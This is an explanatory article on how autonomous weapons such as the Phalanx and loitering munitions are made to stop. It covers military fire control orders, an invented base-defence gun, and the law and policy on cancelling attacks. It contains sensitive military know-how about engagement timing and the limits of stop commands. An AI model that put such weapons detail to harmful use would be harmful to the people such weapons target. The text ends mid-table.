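# How autonomous weapons are made to stop: cease-fire and engagement-pause logic in weapons control software

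## What is an engagement sequence, and where can software stop it?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has switched it on, can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Navies and armies have used some of them since the 1980s, mostly against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. The engagement sequence is the series of steps the weapon takes from detecting an object to shooting at it, and a stop has to interrupt that sequence somewhere. A stop that comes early enough prevents the weapon from firing, but a shell can't be called back once it has been fired.

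### Which weapons count as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, pointed out that the new text drops the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

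The definition has its critics. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or missile that does the damage. That proposal bears directly on stopping, because the computer that picks the target may sit a long way from the gun, and a halt could act at either end. The wording may also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. (The memorandum addresses the "Secretary of War". The department has used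 Department of War as a second name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.)

People often sort weapons instead by what the human does while the weapon works. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, explains the usual vocabulary. With a human "in the loop", the weapon carries out a step and then waits for a person to act before it goes on. With a human "on the loop", it senses, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can break in. A third group runs with nobody watching at all. The CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine of 1979, lay anchored to the sea floor, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any hostile one it heard. (Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so the CAPTOR would fall outside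 it today.)

The directive instead separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, but is designed so that operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous therefore doesn't determine whether anyone can still stop it. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, although it completes the attack on its own. A sailor can stop a ship's gun in the middle of a burst, but the gun is still autonomous if it chooses its own targets.

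American policy does not require that a person always be able to stop an engagement. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist, and CNAS reads the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons the same way. The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. It also calls for a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its set limits to break off or consult an operator.

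### From detection to assessment

CNAS describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call it a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a kill chain. Writers divide it in different ways, but six steps are enough to describe it: detect, track, identify, decide, fire, and assess.

First, a radar, camera or other sensor detects an object. The software then links successive detections into a track, which is a path with a speed and a heading. To identify the object, the software compares its characteristics with a stored library of approved targets, and if nothing matches, the weapon does not attack. Either the software or a person then decides whether to attack the object now. After the weapon fires, its sensors check the result, and if the target is still flying, the sequence loops back for another attempt.

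A stop can take effect at any of the first four steps, before anything has left the weapon. Switching off detection prevents an attack, but the crew can then no longer see what is in the sky. Stops at the identification step are routine and need no human action, because the weapon passes over any object that matches nothing in its library or lies outside the search area. The decision step is the most useful place for a temporary stop. The software has already tracked and identified the object, so it can withhold fire, keep following the object and resume the engagement later.

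Once firing begins, a stop command must take effect before the machinery fires the next shot. It can still prevent further shots at the assessment step, where the weapon determines whether to fire again. If the software wrongly classifies falling wreckage as a live target, the weapon will keep firing at it.

CNAS reports that some people want "meaningful" human control to include the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon at every step of the sequence. No gun could meet that requirement if it were taken literally, because switching off the gun doesn't deactivate a shell already in flight. Requiring the ability to intervene at every step up to release would be more workable.

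### Phalanx: one gun, two modes

Warships carry the Phalanx, a 20-millimetre rotary gun with its own search and tracking radars, as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), an article for the US Navy, describes it as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The Navy has also adapted it for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a product brochure, calls it the only deployed weapon of its class that can autonomously do everything from search to kill assessment.

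Sailors control the gun from a panel near it or from another in the ship's combat information centre. It has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer program identifies a threat, fires at it and assesses whether it has been destroyed, though the operator can stop the engagement with a manual override. In manual mode, the program also identifies the threat but then displays a recommendation to fire, and the gun shoots only when the operator fires it.

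So the same hardware has a human in the loop in one mode and on the loop in the other. If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, confused or dead, the gun does not fire in manual mode but can fire in automatic mode. The operator can therefore stop the gun in manual mode by withholding an action, but in automatic mode somebody has to notice a problem and send a command in time.

According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, an earlier version of the Phalanx in automatic control ranked the first six threats it detected at about 9,100 metres and opened fire at about 3,600. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, would cover the distance between those two points in about 18 seconds and hit the ship 12 seconds later. An alert operator with one missile on the screen could use those 18 seconds to recognise a mistake. With six on the screen,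 which is the situation the automatic mode exists for, the operator would have about three seconds for each.

### The point of no return

Every munition reaches a point in the engagement sequence after which no command can prevent it from striking. That point comes at very different stages for guns, missiles and loitering munitions.

A gun reaches it again with every round, at the instant the round leaves the barrel. General Dynamics gives the Phalanx two rates of fire, 3,000 and 4,500 rounds a minute, or 50 and 75 a second. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, so continuous fire would empty it in 31 seconds at the lower rate and about 21 at the higher. To work out how many rounds are beyond recall when an operator presses stop, let *r* be the rounds fired per second, *d* the delay in seconds between the button and the last shot, and *f* the time a round takes to reach the target. In a burst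 that has already lasted at least *f* seconds, the number is

*N* = *r* × (*d* + *f*)

If we assume, for illustration, a delay *d* of half a second and a flight time *f* of two seconds, *N* is 125 at the lower rate and about 188 at the higher. Better software can shorten *d*, but it can't change *f*.

With a guided missile, the last chance to stop an engagement is usually at launch. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself to the target, and the crew can't call it off unless it has a radio link. Some other missiles take steering corrections over a data link, so the crew can redirect them in flight. Others home on radar energy that the launching ship bounces off the target, and the crew can stop illuminating it. In either case the missile still comes down somewhere, perhaps with a live warhead.

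A loitering munition flies to an area and searches it for something to attack, so minutes or hours pass between launch and strike. With a data link, an operator can call it off until shortly before it strikes, unless jamming blocks the link. If the final dive takes five seconds, and the link delay and the operator's reaction together take three, the operator has to notice a wrong target within the first two seconds of the dive to stop the attack.

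Without a data link, operators cannot command a weapon after launch. CNAS describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American design from after the 1991 Gulf War that could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of attacking the wrong thing too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let the weapon request instructions from an operator, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something else to attack. Even without a link, the weapon's software can end the search or rule out an attack almost until impact, using stored conditions such as a time limit, a boundary or the target library, but people have to set those conditions before launch.

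### An imaginary gun

The mechanisms described later are easier to follow with a simple invented example, a gun at the edge of a military base that defends it against small attack drones. The gun is autonomous because it chooses its own targets. It is also operator-supervised, because one operator watches it from a cabin and can intervene. Under the Department of Defense's rules, a supervised weapon does not need the senior review required for other autonomous weapons if it protects a staffed installation from sudden or massed attack and aims only at equipment.

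The gun is always in one of five states.

| State | What the gun does | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing; the firing circuit has no power | Searching, when the operator switches it on |
| Searching | Scans the sky with its radar | Tracking, when the radar finds an object; halted; off |
| Tracking | Follows the object, identifies it and decides whether to attack | Firing, if the object is a hostile drone in range and no halt condition applies; searching, if the object is harmless or lost; halted; off |
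| Firing | Shoots a burst | Tracking, to assess the result; halted; off |
| Halted | Holds its fire | Searching or tracking, once the halt is over; off |

The directive defines an "operating state" as a variable that reflects the status of the system, and a "state transition matrix" as the set of moves it can make between states. There are twenty possible moves between five states, and the most important are the ones the matrix leaves out. The system can start firing only from the tracking state, so a gun that has just been turned on, or has just come out of a halt, has to follow and identify an object before it can shoot at it.

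Suppose the radar picks up a drone at four kilometres, the gun can reach one kilometre, and the drone flies at 40 metres a second. The operator has 75 seconds before the first shot, and the gun can fire for another 25 seconds before the drone arrives. The operator's 75 seconds are comfortable for one drone, but if twenty arrive together, the operator has less than four seconds for each.

### Orders, software conditions and interlocks

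People often conflate three things that can keep this gun from firing. Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders to people about when and how they may use force. Software conditions are tests the program runs, which someone wrote to try to carry out those orders. A physical interlock is a device that breaks the firing circuit or blocks the mechanism regardless of the program's output. On some hand-operated guns, for instance, the trigger works only while the gunner also holds down a switch in the grip.

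At the imaginary base, the commander orders that nobody fire across the north road while a supply convoy is on it, from two o'clock until three. A technician turns this order into a software condition that withholds fire on any bearing from 350 to 10 degrees between those times. Separately, the manufacturer has fitted the mount with a switch that cuts the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at the barracks.

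The convoy runs late, and the commander extends the order by radio to half past three, but the software still uses the original end time. At one minute past three, the software, working as programmed, allows the gun to fire across the road in breach of the commander's orders. The switch on the mount doesn't prevent this because it responds only to the barrel's angle.

The switch's crudeness is also an advantage. If the technician had entered the gun's compass heading 20 degrees off, the software's forbidden sector would have moved off the road altogether, but the switch would still have protected the barracks.

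## How does ceasing fire differ from pausing an engagement?

The commander of the imaginary base could have protected the late convoy by ordering the gun to stop. American air defenders have several orders for stopping fire, which differ in whether they apply to one target or everything in the sky and in what happens to missiles already in the air. In general, an order to cease fire stops the shooting until someone gives a new order, while an engagement pause is temporary and keeps the weapon ready to resume the same attack. The distinction is less clear in the official definitions, because a unit that has ceased fire usually keeps tracking its target.

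### Cease fire, cease engagement and hold fire

The U.S. Army (2020) calls these commands fire control orders in its air and missile defence manual, FM 3-01. Commanders use them to direct or prevent individual engagements, and can send them by voice or as data. Control software may therefore receive an order directly, without a person in between who could ask what the sender meant.

The Department of Defense's joint dictionary (2001), as amended through March 2009, defines "cease fire" in two ways. For anyone firing any weapon, it is a command "to stop engaging the target". For air defence units, it is a command "to refrain from firing on, but to continue to track, an airborne object", and missiles already in flight continue to intercept. The dictionary has no entry for "cease engagement".

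The U.S. Army manual treats cease engagement and cease fire as one order. The unit must "stop the firing sequence against a designated target", but it may continue to track, and missiles in flight continue to intercept. Commanders normally give this order to keep two weapons from attacking the same target, so they have no reason to call back a missile in flight. Hold fire is an emergency order, mainly for protecting friendly or neutral aircraft. The unit stops firing, and "missiles already in flight must be prevented from intercepting" if technically possible. The definition doesn't mention tracking.

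Whether a crew can stop a missile after launch depends on its guidance. A crew can't stop a fire-and-forget missile such as the small, heat-seeking Stinger, but one type of Patriot missile needs the Patriot radar throughout the engagement, so its crew may be able to make the attack fail. If the imaginary gun is firing at a single drone, hold fire and cease fire leave the same number of shells in the air.

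The newer *Brevity* (2025), a list of radio code words that the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) publishes for all the American services, separates the two orders that the Army merges. CEASE ENGAGEMENT tells air defence units to "stop tactical action against a specified target". CEASE FIRE means "Stop firing, do not open fire", with no target named. Units keep tracking after CEASE FIRE, and missiles in flight continue to intercept. For CEASE ENGAGEMENT, the list mentions missiles in flight only in its definition for fighter aircraft, and there too they continue. HOLD FIRE is an emergency order to "stop firing on a designated target and destroy missiles in flight".

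In the Army's manual, cease fire covers one target and the definition of hold fire mentions no particular target, while the 2025 list does the reverse. A crew could also obey the Army's version of hold fire by steering a missile away from an aircraft, but the 2025 version requires them to destroy the missile. People who have trained together can often work out from the situation which meaning the speaker intends, but software applies whichever definition its programmers chose.

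### Which definition applies

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) has no entry for cease fire or cease engagement. It excludes radio code words and most terms that only one service or specialty uses, which may explain the omission. The orders are still in use, as the 2025 list shows.

The Army cites the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) as the source of its wording. That publication takes precedence over a single service's manual if the two conflict. Under it, American commanders in a multinational force are to follow that force's procedures where the United States has ratified them. This could change what a stop order means, because ALSSA marks both CEASE ENGAGEMENT and HOLD FIRE as differing from NATO's meanings. An American battery that joined a NATO force might have to learn NATO's meanings, and someone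 would have to check that its software used them too.

### Orders that pause an attack

Patriot and THAAD, two American missile-defence systems, have an order called engage hold. In automatic mode, the order prevents the system from automatically attacking one specified target, but missiles already in flight continue. According to the U.S. Army, crews use it mainly during an engagement, so that the system doesn't start a redundant second one before the first is complete. This is close to an engagement pause, because the system holds back a further attack until the result of the first is known.

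A unit can also choose to wait. The Department of Defense's 2009 dictionary defines "action deferred" as withholding action on a track "for better tactical advantage" while weapons are available and commitment is pending. At the imaginary base, the operator might let a drone fly past the fuel store before shooting it down over an empty field, even though no order forbids an earlier shot.

Artillery crews use "check firing", which the 2009 dictionary defines as a command "to cause a temporary halt in firing" for artillery, mortars and naval guns supporting troops ashore. ALSSA calls it an immediate pause and adds that crews may need to coordinate with others before resuming. An observer might give the command after seeing a friendly patrol walk towards the target.

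Check firing can't stop shells already in the air, and artillery shells often fly for much longer than rounds from a close-range gun. Suppose six guns each fire a shell every 15 seconds, and each shell takes 30 seconds to land. On average, 12 shells are in the air when the observer calls, even if the crews react instantly, so the call comes too late if the patrol is already close to the target.

The code phrase CONTINUE DRY tells a pilot to carry on with the present manoeuvre without permission to release weapons. Software can pause an engagement in the same way, by blocking the command to fire while the weapon continues to detect, track and aim. An observer may then see the barrel following an aircraft and reasonably conclude that the gun is about to shoot.

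### Weapons control status

Fire control orders deal with engagements case by case. A weapons control status is a standing permission, which an air defence commander sets for a particular area and time. It can apply to a weapon system, a block of airspace or a type of aircraft. The U.S. Army lists three:

- **Weapons free:** units may attack anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
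- **Weapons tight:** units may attack only targets they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

Suppose the imaginary gun is tracking a drone that its software can't identify. The gun may shoot under weapons free, which allows fire at anything not identified as friendly, but it must wait under weapons tight, which allows fire only at targets identified as hostile. Only the test in the software changes between the two cases.

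Weapons hold is easy to confuse with hold fire. Hold fire is an emergency order to stop shooting immediately, and it also covers missiles in flight, which the definition of weapons hold does not. Weapons hold still allows a crew to defend itself. If a button were labelled "HOLD", the operator would have to guess whether it meant weapons hold, hold fire or engage hold.

A fire control order has to reach the weapon to take effect, but a weapons control status also remains in force when communications fail. A unit that loses all contact with its headquarters continues under its existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier instructions. If its last status was weapons free, it remains weapons free, even if friendly aircraft have since entered the area.

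The Army's short-range counter-rocket units use a land-based version of the Phalanx. Rockets arrive too quickly for approval to pass through the chain of command, so the Army generally delegates these engagements to the lowest level that the rules, fire control orders and weapons control status allow. For a gun like the one at the imaginary base, the weapons control status someone set that morning may matter more than any order sent during the attack.

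### Calling off a loitering munition

An operator's command for a loitering munition to abandon its attack is often called a wave-off. The word comes from naval aviation, where a wave-off is an order for a pilot to give up a landing and go round again. The munition pulls out of its dive and returns to circling, if it still has the height, speed and radio link to do so.

The air defence orders fit loitering munitions badly. Cease fire lets missiles already in flight continue, and a loitering munition is in flight from the moment of launch. Software that applied the rule literally would keep the next munition in its tube but let the one overhead attack. ALSSA's nearest term is ABORT, which can mean ending an attack before weapons release, but the crew already released the munition when they launched it, perhaps half an hour earlier.

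A wave-off therefore needs its own definition, including what the munition does next. It might circle, fly to a safe area or destroy itself. If the battery has ten minutes left, circling can delay the choice between the other two by at most ten minutes.

### Ceasefires between warring parties

A political ceasefire is an agreement between the parties to a war, but the term is close to the one for the command. The 2009 dictionary lists the command "cease fire" directly before "cease fire line", which refers the reader to the demarcation line of an armistice. A political ceasefire does not affect a weapon's software until someone enters it, usually as a new status, a boundary or a time.

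Simple mistakes can spoil that translation. Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon local time at the imaginary base, which is two hours ahead of universal time. The gun's clock runs on universal time, but the technician enters 12:00 instead of 10:00, so the gun stays on its old setting until 2 p.m. local time.

The technician also has to choose which setting to enter. If the ceasefire agreement lets each side defend itself, switching the gun off goes further than it requires, and weapons hold may be a better match. If the ceasefire collapses overnight, the gun stays on weapons hold until someone changes the setting.

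### Five questions about any stop

The table compares these stops. The official definitions often leave out how long an order lasts and who lifts it, so several entries in the last two columns are inferences from how the orders work.

| Stop | What stops | What continues | Munitions in flight | How long it lasts | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement | The attack on one target | Attacks on other targets; tracking, in the Army's manual | Carry on | Until a new order | The commander controlling the engagement |
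| Cease fire (2025 wording) | All firing | Tracking | Carry on | Until a new order | The commander controlling the engagement |
| Hold fire | Firing; at one target in the 2025 wording | Not stated | The crew must stop or destroy them, where possible | Until a new order | The commander controlling the engagement |
| Engage hold | The automatic attack on one target | Automatic attacks on other targets | Carry on | Usually until the current engagement is complete | The operator or a commander |
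| Check firing | Firing by the guns concerned | Preparation for the next shot, if safe | Shells carry on | Temporarily | Whoever ordered it, perhaps after coordination |
| Weapons hold | Firing without a specific order | Self-defence; engagements that a higher authority orders | Not stated | For the period the commander sets | The air defence commander or a delegate |
| Wave-off | One munition's attack | Its flight, and perhaps its search | The munition turns away | Until a new command or an empty battery | The operator |
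| Political ceasefire | Whatever the parties agree to stop | Whatever the agreement allows | No effect unless someone acts | As long as the agreement holds | The parties; then someone must update the software |

A weapon can be under more than one of these at once. The imaginary gun might be on weapons tight for the whole day and under a cease engagement order for one drone. If the officer cancels that order, the gun may attack the drone again only if its software has identified the drone as hostile.

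### One message, two guns

Suppose the base gets a second gun for its south side, from a different manufacturer. An officer in a command post can now send orders to both guns as data. The north gun's programmers used the Army's 2020 definition of cease fire, which covers one designated target. The south gun's programmers used the 2025 definition, which covers all firing.

Three drones approach. Number 14 is the base's own survey drone, which both guns have wrongly classified as hostile. Numbers 15 and 16 are hostile and coming from the north and the south. The officer recognises the survey drone, selects 14 on the screen and sends "cease fire". Both guns acknowledge the order.

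The north gun stops its attack on target 14 but keeps tracking it, and shoots down target 15. The south gun stops firing altogether and tracks target 16 all the way to the base. The two guns' acknowledgements look identical on the screen, and if target 16 was a kilometre away when the order arrived, the officer has 25 seconds to notice that the south gun has stopped firing.

Later that day a medical helicopter has to take off, and the officer wants neither gun to fire at anything. The officer sends "cease fire" again, with drone 17 still selected from an earlier engagement. The south gun holds all fire. The north gun stops attacking 17 but remains free to fire at anything else it classifies as hostile. If it misidentifies the helicopter, as it did the survey drone, it can shoot at the helicopter while the officer believes both guns have stopped.

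Both guns worked as their programmers intended, so testing each one against its own specification would not have revealed the problem. Engineers could reduce the risk by replacing the single word with a message that answers the table's five questions. In the first case, the message might tell each gun to stop attacking 14, keep tracking it, continue attacking other hostile drones and wait for the officer to cancel the order.

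If each gun had acknowledged the order by reporting the state it had entered, the officer would have seen "holding fire on 14" from the north gun and "holding fire on all targets" from the south gun, and could have corrected the order while 16 was still approaching.

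## What do law and policy require of a stop function?

No treaty requires the maker of an autonomous gun to fit a stop control. The law of armed conflict requires people to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but they can only do so if the weapon can be stopped. American policy also requires weapons to be designed so that they stop or get an operator's input if they can't keep within their limits. Governments have discussed an international agreement on autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they gave an expert group two more years to draft one.

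### The duty to call off an attack

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. If it becomes apparent during an attack that the target is not military or has special legal protection, as hospitals do, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. They must do the same if it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

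The United States has not ratified the protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regards the duty as customary law, which binds even countries that have not joined the treaty. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 reissued in March 2026, describes the customary duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The sentence in Article 57 does not limit the duty to what is "feasible", which means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

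"Suspend" and "cancel" correspond roughly to an engagement pause and a cease-fire order. If the imaginary gun is tracking a hostile drone over a crowded market, the operator can suspend the attack until the drone has passed, so that the wreckage falls on open ground. If the drone turns out to belong to a television crew, the operator must cancel the attack.

The duty in Article 57 applies only once the problem "becomes apparent", so nobody breaks it by failing to act on something they could not have known. A gunner firing by hand is usually the person who notices the problem, but when the gun runs by itself, its camera may record a market while the operator is looking at another screen. Article 57 doesn't settle whether the danger is apparent once the system has the data or only once a person has seen it.

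### Surrender and injury

Article 41 of the same treaty prohibits attackers from targeting anyone they recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

A person can gain this protection within seconds during an attack, so a weapon that shoots at people needs a way to stop at that moment. The problem seldom arises for the imaginary gun, which shoots at uncrewed drones. Programmers would struggle to write the halt condition, because soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the countries that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to negotiate. In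 sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may also look much like one about to shoulder it.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban such use. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know who will trigger a strike, or when. Artillery is legal even though a crew ten miles away can't see a white flag, but the crew does choose a particular target and time. This difference grows with the area and length of the weapon's search, from small when it searches one field for two minutes to large when it searches a whole district all day.

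### Who has to stop a weapon that runs alone?

Some of the duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the sentence about cancelling an attack does not specify who must do it. At the imaginary base, the duty could fall on the operator in the cabin, the commander who set the weapons control status, or both. The programmers also affected whether the gun would stop, but they may have finished their work years earlier.

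Governments disagree about whether this is a gap in the law. Some want new rules because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN talks on these weapons. The Indian news site ThePrint reported his account in March 2026. The ICRC also wants new rules, but it holds that the existing duty still applies when the weapon runs alone. In its view, a person always makes the decision to launch an attack, remains accountable for it and cannot delegate the legal judgement to a machine.

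People also disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, much as some rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays them. On this view, if an operator switches the gun on at six in the morning and it fires at a drone at two in the afternoon, the attack has lasted eight hours, and somebody had a duty to call it off throughout. Others argue that the attack begins only when the weapon selects its target. The drone reaches the base 100 seconds after the radar detects it, so the duty would then last less than two minutes.

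The ICRC's reading gives civilians more protection, but it stretches the protocol's definition of attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, since a gun scanning an empty sky does no violence. Under this reading, the person who switches the gun on also has the difficult task of judging in advance whether every strike it might make over those eight hours would be lawful. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only with strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings.

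The ICRC says that a weapon's own safeguards, such as a timer that switches it off, are not enough on their own to fulfil the duty to cancel an attack, and that instructions issued before the attack aren't either.

The customary rule requires only what is feasible. On a narrow reading, the user of a weapon with no stop control has met the rule, because nobody could feasibly stop the weapon. That reading would create an incentive to use such weapons. The ICRC rejects it, arguing that the choice of an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different one, and that the law may sometimes oblige a commander to choose the weapon that people can stop. The argument is weaker for a last-resort defensive gun like the Phalanx, which might miss the missile if a person had to approve each shot.

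### What the Red Cross wants designers to build

The ICRC infers from the duty to cancel that weapons must let users monitor what is happening around them, intervene, and deactivate them "in a timely manner". It says a weapon that doesn't allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must also have a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the military purpose it was launched for.

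This requirement would change little for most weapons in use today. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. The requirement would matter more for loitering munitions that operate without a data link, since their users would have to rely entirely on the self-destruct mechanism and its backup.

### The Pentagon's stop-or-ask rule

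The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, required weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe that matched the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that couldn't do so had to terminate the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The 2023 version added a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the time limit, and changed "seek" to "obtain".

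The change of verb could matter when a link fails. Under the 2012 wording, a designer could have argued that a munition that sent a request and received no reply had sought input and could continue the engagement. The 2023 wording requires it to receive an answer or end the engagement.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, comments on the new text line by line. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security. He reads the added limits as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". He also notes that the standard for testing and training is softer. In 2012 they had to "ensure" that weapons would behave as required, and since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic about what testing can achieve, but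 the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

The rule deals with a weapon that is about to exceed its limits. It probably wouldn't help if the imaginary gun mistook the base's own survey drone for a hostile one, because the gun would be firing inside its sector and within its permitted hours. Three other parts of the directive come closer to requiring a stop control:

- Both versions require clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.
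- The 2023 version incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A gun that runs on simple fixed rules might not count as AI.
- An operator-supervised weapon must let operators end an engagement even after a weapon failure, so its stop control has to work when other parts are broken. This is only a definition, however. A weapon that doesn't meet it may need senior approval, but the directive doesn't ban it.

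The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not require a stop control, because a commander could exercise all of that judgement before switching the weapon on. Scharre notes that the department left the phrase unchanged in 2023 and that American diplomats have made it the centrepiece of their position at the UN.

Two changes to the directive in 2023 made a physical stop less certain. The 2012 version let a supervised weapon skip senior review only if it was in the same place as the people it defended, who could therefore shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend a base from somewhere else or protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version has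 no equivalent sentence, although a weapon designed to do so would now count as having an autonomous mode.

Senior officials must check that a weapon follows the stop-or-ask rule before they approve its formal development. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the rule itself, which appears in a different part of the directive, but it removes one of the checks that the weapon follows it.

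### The 2026 review of the definitions

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed around September 2026. In July, Tan had argued that the definitions should be updated rather than overhauled.

The effect on stopping depends on which definitions the department changes. The stop-or-ask rule covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so moving the boundary between them would change which weapons need senior review, but the rule would still apply to all of them. Redefining "operator", which means a person in the 2023 text, could have a larger effect. If the term also covered software, a weapon at the edge of its search area could satisfy the rule by getting permission from another program.

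### China's test

In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty would ban, and acceptable ones, which governments would regulate. An unacceptable weapon would be one that is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons would remain under human control, and people could suspend them at any time.

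This proposal deals with stopping more directly than the American directive does, but its ban would be narrow if it covered only weapons with all five features. A weapon that nobody could stop would fall outside the ban if it could tell a tank from a bus. A weapon whose stop command worked one time in ten might also fall outside it, because terminating it would not be impossible. The condition for acceptable weapons is too strict, because any gun with a shell in flight would fail it.

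### The draft text in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

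ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft of the group's report. One paragraph would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Another requires human judgement and control and lists four measures to put them into practice. Others require testing in realistic and varied conditions, and require the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from the day before the group adopted the report, so the final wording may differ.

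The ICRC asked for two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The restriction, which earlier drafts had included, would make some late cancellations unnecessary, although neither addition concerns a stop control. A tank remains a military target between the weapon's activation and its strike, but a bus carrying soldiers may go back to carrying civilians in that time, and somebody would then have to call off the attack.

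The final report defines lethal autonomous weapon systems as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari's blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares this with earlier drafts, which covered only "functionally integrated" components. The chair of the talks considered the meaning unchanged, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer at a command post may confirm it and any of several guns may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Under the broader wording, a duty of human control might extend to the computer as well as the gun. It could also become harder to decide in advance which component needs the stop control.

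The definition also covers only weapons capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. The imaginary gun aims only at uncrewed drones, so its owner might argue that it falls outside the definition. A critic could answer that the definition depends on what the gun is capable of hitting, which includes a crewed helicopter.

### What the Review Conference decided

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the experts' report understated their progress but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states supported using the group's text to negotiate one. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block a mandate to negotiate.

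According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the Review Conference that ended on 21 November 2026 told the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, but postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

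Until governments agree on new rules, international law will continue to regulate how these weapons are stopped mainly through the general duties in Articles 41 and 57 and their customary equivalents. A binding protocol would not take effect until states ratified it, which would happen after 2028.

### How fast, and how reliable?

| Text | Status | What it requires | How fast or reliable the stop must be |
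|---|---|---|---|
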